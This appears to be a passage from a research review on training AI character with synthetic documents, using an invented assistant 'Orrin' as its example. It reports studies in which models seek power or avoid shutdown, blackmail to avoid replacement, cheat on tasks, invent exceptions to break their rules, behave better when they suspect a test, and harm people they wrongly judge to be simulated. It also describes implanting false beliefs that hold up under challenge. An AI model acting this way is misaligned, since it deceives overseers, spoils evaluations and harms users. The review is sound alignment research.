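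They then tried adding the documents only near the end of base training. One model got them in the second stage, roughly the last tenth of training, and another in a short extra stage that made up the last 1%. Each used about 500 million tokens of these documents, roughly a tenth of the original 5.5 billion. Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model's choices. After post-training, the model that had seen them only at the very end still showed most of the benefit, choosing the harmful option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen them throughout.

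There are at least two possible explanations. The first 500 million tokens may have taught the model nearly everything the documents could teach, so the other five billion added little. Or the documents may have had a stronger effect because they came last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the second possibility about its own results, noting that text learned last may be more salient in the model's memory. Tice and colleagues changed the amount and the timing together, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. It lacks a model that gets 500 million tokens of these documents spread over the whole of training.

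The two-point difference may also be due to chance. Each main training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Whichever explanation is right, adding documents late is far cheaper for a developer than pretraining a new model, and it lets the developer try several versions on the same base model.

Tice and colleagues' results with fiction show that the number of tokens means little without the right content. They rewrote public-domain fiction to include a good AI, producing about 880 million tokens of stories. One was a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked substantially worse than the documents about high-stakes choices, which had fewer tokens. Kutasov and colleagues got good results from far fewer stories, so fiction itself probably isn't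 the problem. The AI was often not the main character in Tice and colleagues' stories, and the plots had less in common with the test than the high-stakes documents did.

### When a flat curve misleads

A score can stop improving because the test has become too easy, even if the model could still learn more from the description. Slocum and colleagues' plausible facts seemed almost fully learned at 10,000 documents when tested with simple questions, but the harder test still showed progress. Similarly, if Orrin reports 98% of the errors in friendly conversations, more documents can hardly raise that figure, but they might still make it more likely to report errors when a manager has told it to keep quiet.

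Returns may also flatten because the documents have run out of new content. A developer who keeps sampling from the same few prompts adds tokens but few new events, and a lack of new events held back Slocum and colleagues' models on questions about a fact's consequences. Early on, even a little variety can help. In Berglund and colleagues' test, paraphrasing a tenth of the copies was enough for a measurable effect. Later, the developer may need new situations rather than more paraphrases. If progress resumes after the developer writes documents about new events, the text caused the earlier plateau, not the model.

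Sometimes another part of the training is the obstacle. Slocum and colleagues' smallest adapter needed more passes, Baines and colleagues' smallest model did not respond to the charter at all, and Hahm and colleagues' characters needed a cue. In each case, a graph of behavior against document count could look flat at a low level. Asking the model about the description can help identify the problem. If it can't recall the content, it may need more training or a larger adapter. If it recalls the content perfectly but doesn't act on it, another million tokens of the same kind probably won't help much.

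Too much synthetic text can also damage a model's general abilities. Tice and colleagues gave their finished models seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The average score was 49% without the added documents, 47% for both models that got them late, and 45% for the model that got them throughout. The larger amount seems to have done more harm, though the researchers could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% with documents throughout, but only to 63% when they came at the very end.

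Yang and colleagues suspect similar damage in the model they trained on the original books, which performed slightly worse after training than before. When they trained on EntiGraph's documents, they mixed in ordinary pretraining text to limit the loss. This makes training longer and may also weaken the effect of the description, so a developer has to measure both. An assistant that has become worse at arithmetic might report fewer errors because it notices fewer, and on a graph of Orrin's honesty this would look the same as if the description had stopped working.

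To show saturation, an experiment would have to double the document set more than once, add new content each time, and find no gain on a difficult test while the model's other abilities stayed intact. None of these experiments on character did all of that. Tice and colleagues came closest when they found a small gain from five billion extra tokens, but the timing also changed, so the other explanation could still account for the result.

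## How far from the description does the behavior hold, and for how long?

A steady score describes a model's behavior only in the kind of situation tested and at the stage of training when the developer tested it. Suppose all the documents about the invented assistant Orrin concern invoices. A test might ask about an invoice from another trade. A question about a wrong dose in a medical record would be further from the description, and a test that gave Orrin control of a payroll system and recorded what it did after a mistake would be further still. The developer will probably also train the model on other material after the documents, and some users will try to talk Orrin out of its honesty.

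### New scenarios in the same format

Tice and colleagues measured behavior with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is harmful but would help an AI achieve many different goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it serve either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own.

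The added documents covered the 2,671 questions drawn from sources such as blog posts and podcasts. The researchers wrote no documents about the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. They also trained one model on documents in which AIs misbehave, and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. Before any post-training, the models chose the harmful action at these rates:

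| Training text | Described scenarios | Undescribed scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misbehavior by four fifths in the scenarios they described and by slightly more in other scenarios. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by six percentage points in the scenarios they described but had no effect in others.

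The second row suggests a reason for this difference. Removing text about AI lowered the rate on the undescribed scenarios from 40% to 22%, so the model had apparently already learned from ordinary web text to predict bad behavior from AIs. More documents depicting such behavior would add little beyond the details of particular scenarios. Tice and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The undescribed scenarios were fairly close to the described ones, though. The same model wrote both groups of questions, and both offer two options about subjects such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers had also given their models a billion tokens of practice with multiple-choice questions. The fall from 40% to 6% is good evidence that a description can affect a model's choices in scenarios nobody described, at least when the model only has to pick an option. The models were too weak for long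 tasks with tools, so the researchers couldn't test whether they would act the same way in those.

### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these documents in a more capable model. The researchers started with a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on as many about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither set.

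All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so differences in general ability can't explain the results.

The researchers tested the models on the original two-option questions and then on tests less and less like the documents. The chat tests measured, for example, whether a model follows OpenAI's published rules and whether it uses blackmail to avoid being replaced. The tasks with tools measured whether a model secretly breaks rules or cheats on coding problems that have no honest solution.

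| Kind of test | Documents about good AIs, compared with documents about bad AIs | Documents about good AIs, compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions | Better, with a smaller gap on the undescribed scenarios | Better |
| Seven chat tests | Better on one, worse on one, similar on five | The same or better |
| Tasks with tools | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

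Even on the two-option questions, the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. On most of the chat tests, further reinforcement learning improved behavior regardless of which documents the model was trained on.

On every chat test, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents, which is hard to explain. OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than the behavior in them. Either set could make alignment more salient to the model, which might help it learn good habits faster during reinforcement learning. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs also chose harmful actions less often than their model trained on ordinary web text. But their post-training included examples of safe behavior and OpenAI's did not, so it isn't clear what good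 habits OpenAI's model would have been learning.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Documents about good AIs helped in both when the test was a two-option question, and Tice and colleagues never ran chat tests or tasks with tools. The effect may have been smaller in the larger model because that model probably had far more other training, and because it reasoned before answering, which may have let it reach a different answer than it would have given immediately. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may be too few and that adding the documents earlier might work better. Timing alone is a weak explanation, because the small models still got most of the benefit when they received the documents late.

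The content of the documents may matter more. Kutasov and colleagues lowered Claude's blackmail rate with documents that discussed its constitution and narrated the motives of admirable AIs. OpenAI's documents instead showed many fictional AIs choosing between two actions. OpenAI has not yet tried documents about a model's own rules or examples of reasoning about those rules, though it lists both as options. Its negative result is therefore strong evidence that this kind of fictional scenario doesn't change an agent's conduct, but weaker evidence against character descriptions in general.

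### How a change fades with distance

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, measured how changes spread from one subject to another. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift shrank as the test questions moved from politics toward a broader worldview, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

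In another experiment, they used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the model's attitude on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in later tasks. They conclude that preferences stated in conversation spread to behavior more readily than beliefs learned from documents. But the conversations presumably showed an assistant holding the opinions, while the documents were about industries and medicine. A model can learn that an industry treats animals badly without learning anything about how the model should behave.

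Documents can affect a wider range of behavior when they are about the assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* trained small Llama models on documents claiming that helpful, harmless and honest AIs naturally develop empathy for animals. The documents didn't mention compassion for people, but the model trained on them showed more of it than a model trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further chat training. In another experiment, documents that linked animal welfare to AI assistants raised compassion scores more than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI.

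What larger models learn may spread less to related statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to estimate the probability that two Llama models assigned to various statements. After training on false baking instructions, the estimate for related statements rose by 27 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate for the false claim itself rose by 38 points, but the estimate for related statements fell by 2. Estimates for unrelated statements also changed in the smaller model, so part of its 27-point rise may have come from a general shift in its estimates. Each group contained only 20 statements.

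### Putting a belief under pressure

Slocum and colleagues tested implanted facts under more kinds of pressure than anyone has applied to a character in these experiments. They considered a belief deep if the model used it in distant tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represented real knowledge. They used 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Example |
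|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Slightly earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

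One study compared training on documents with using the most convincing of 20 system prompts for each claim. Both methods worked well on distant tasks. A model that had learned the false cake temperature used it when writing oven software, though nobody had asked about temperature. One that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A developer who tests only whether Orrin's honesty reaches distant tasks therefore can't tell whether training has established the trait or a prompt is temporarily producing it.

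When the researchers challenged the models by telling them to answer from first principles, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the trained models changed their answers only slightly. In debates, the trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing supporting details from the documents. When asked to find errors in a passage containing the false claim, the trained models usually missed it unless it was very implausible.

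The researchers also told a model that had not been trained on a claim to pretend that the claim was true. It answered simple questions about the claim as well as a trained model would, but did poorly when told to examine its own reasoning as well. An assistant that is only pretending to be like Orrin might likewise pass an ordinary test, so a developer has to include test instructions that give it a reason to stop pretending.

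Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the model's beliefs. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained on some of the claims, to think in up to 30 steps or as if it had a full working day, and to look for contradictions. They also forced it to reason for exact numbers of tokens, up to about 1,200, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. In one case it recalled that recipes usually recommend 350°F and still chose 450°F. The model rarely changed a position it had taken early in its reasoning, so the extra reasoning may not have tested its beliefs much.

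### Why implausible claims stay brittle

The trained model applied the false law of gravity in some tasks but not in others. Under this inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the real inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. It had evidently kept its knowledge of the real law.

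This is probably because the inverse cube law conflicts with much of what the model has already learned. The documents would have to explain why the planets still have stable orbits and why a year is still the same length. An opponent could attack any point the documents leave unexplained. By contrast, a false story about a golfer's career contradicts very little. This would also explain why the probability a model assigns to a false answer before training is a good predictor of how well the training works.

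Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal states to tell ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes generally classified these claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But they gave similar results for prompted models, which gave up the claims easily when challenged, so this test alone is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a belief.

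In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 ordinary claims it had not been trained on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe still picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all those about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about slightly earlier events, which suggests that the model represented these much like real knowledge.

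A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The researchers found that this probe relied partly on features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than web text does. Documents that repeatedly express surprise at Orrin's honesty could similarly mark it as unusual, even if they all describe it correctly.

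For characters, the closest equivalent of an implausible fact may be a trait that conflicts with what pretraining text says about AIs. For example, a model could describe itself as indifferent to shutdown in ordinary conversation, then act differently in a scenario that resembles a science fiction plot. But an opponent can't disprove a value the way they can disprove a false law of physics. A trait may also be easier to hold consistently than a false fact, since being an honest assistant is compatible with the rest of what the model knows.

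A reminder in the prompt doesn't always help, either. Adding a persuasive prompt to the document-trained models slightly strengthened some plausible claims but significantly weakened blatant falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues don't explain this, and it may not apply to character, but a developer should test a reminder before relying on it.

### After unrelated chat training

Compassion for animals is a useful trait for studying later training because most post-training says little about it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animal welfare. A language model then graded the copies' answers to 26 questions, judging for example whether they considered harm to animals and suggested inexpensive ways to reduce it. The researchers repeated the test after training both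 copies on ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with animals:

| Later examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6, and after 5,000 examples to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million, so the first row doesn't show that documents are the better format. The fall from 76.8% to 47.9% is more informative because it compares the document-trained model with itself. It shows that a modest amount of unrelated training removed much of what the model had gained.

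The later rise in both columns probably has little to do with compassion. In a separate experiment, ordinary chat training raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, apparently because the model became better at answering questions. The same effect could explain why the model trained on questions and answers gained 11 points from conversations about other subjects. A developer who looked only at the final scores could mistake that gain for a stronger trait.

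Tice and colleagues found that the effect persisted much more strongly after far more chat training. They trained their models on 2.15 million conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed by a system prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AIs still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

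*Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that the order of training may explain the difference, because its models were trained as assistants before they were trained on the documents. But it also reports that chat training greatly reduced compassion in a model that started from the base version of Llama, so order can't be the only reason. Tice and colleagues also used about a thousand times as much descriptive text, and their test offered two fixed options, which may detect a weak tendency more easily than open questions do.

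The 25-point advantage also depends on what post-training covers. Its safety examples mainly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking. The researchers think this is why the model trained on documents about good AIs became slightly worse during post-training. The documents might have added less if the post-training examples had taught the same behavior. The researchers also report that the benefit lasted through further harmless training, but that the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later trained the model on narrowly harmful data.

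### When the reward supports or opposes the character

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether descriptive documents still help after reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behavior. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One got only general training on conversations and tasks with tools. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution. One of these then got the same general training, another was trained on good examples of harmless answers, and the third on good answers to questions about the model's values.

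The versions trained on the documents kept outperforming the baseline during reinforcement learning, even though the baseline improved too. The researchers conclude that combining the documents with the rewards produced a better final model. But they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

Khursheed and colleagues tested this harder case by rewarding models for breaking rules in the constitutions they had learned. Character training made the models slower to learn one kind of rule-breaking, but they still learned both kinds tested. Continuing to reward them for following their constitutions on other prompts slowed the first kind further but did not stop it. The models kept some of their training. For example, they still cheated less than the original model on tasks that looked unlike the ones where cheating had been rewarded.

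A model whose constitution left out the particular rule was slowed about as much, so the delay did not depend on describing that rule. Some other part of the character training must have caused it, perhaps the general practice of weighing a request before answering. Resistance to a bad reward alone would therefore not show that Orrin's documents about honesty are working. The developer would have to compare Orrin with a version trained on a similar description that leaves out honesty.

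After character training, when the models broke a rule, their reasoning much more often included an argument that the rule did not apply to the request. They had learned their constitution well enough to produce arguments for exceptions, and reminding them of it did not restore their earlier behavior. A character's principles can therefore remain prominent in a model's reasoning after they stop controlling its behavior.

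In other studies, trained behavior held up better. Schoen and colleagues, as cited by Khursheed and colleagues, found that the effect of training against secret rule-breaking weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning on general abilities. Jagadeesh and colleagues' models, trained with rewards for beneficial traits, also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of ordinary training. Both projects trained behavior directly, so their results may not extend to a character described to a model only in documents. The charter documents studied by Baines and colleagues had a much more fragile effect, which a small share of conflicting examples in later training overrode.

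### When the model suspects a test

Nearly all this evidence comes from staged situations. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could do well at every distance from the description, and after every round of training, even if its behavior isn't settled. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

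A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where this suspicion affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

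*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that directly changed a model's suspicion that it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They still show that one sentence about testing can change a model's behavior considerably.

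The effect on a test score is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of situations in which a model suspects a test, p the rate of good behavior when it does, and q the rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

s × p + (1 − s) × q

In a made-up example, Orrin reports 99% of its errors when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test situations, its score is 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.60, or about 97%. If it suspects one in only 5% of ordinary work, it reports about 62% of its errors there. Repeating the test with new wording or new subjects would still give about 97%, as long as Orrin suspected a test as often.

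Looking only at the cases where Orrin suspected nothing has limited use. Orrin would suspect nothing in 40 out of 1,000 test runs, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Those 40 might also involve unusually little temptation. The developer would learn more by running the same situations with and without signs of a test, as peralice did.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was harming were simulated, and went ahead with the harm. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that the true rate of good behavior is always lower than the measured rate.

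Training on descriptive documents may make a model better at recognizing tests. Many of the documents in OpenAI's experiment were about AIs facing a dilemma under observation, a situation that many safety tests also present. OpenAI acknowledges that such training could make a model more aware of tests instead of better behaved, and it did not control for this. Greater awareness could also explain why documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs both improved some chat scores, since either set would teach a model to recognize the situation.

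One of OpenAI's chat tests avoids part of the problem by having the model write the next reply in real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that tend to bring out deception. A developer could test Orrin the same way, using real conversations in which an assistant had made a mistake. Orrin would then see real customers' disorganized messages and fewer signs that anyone was checking whether it admitted the error.
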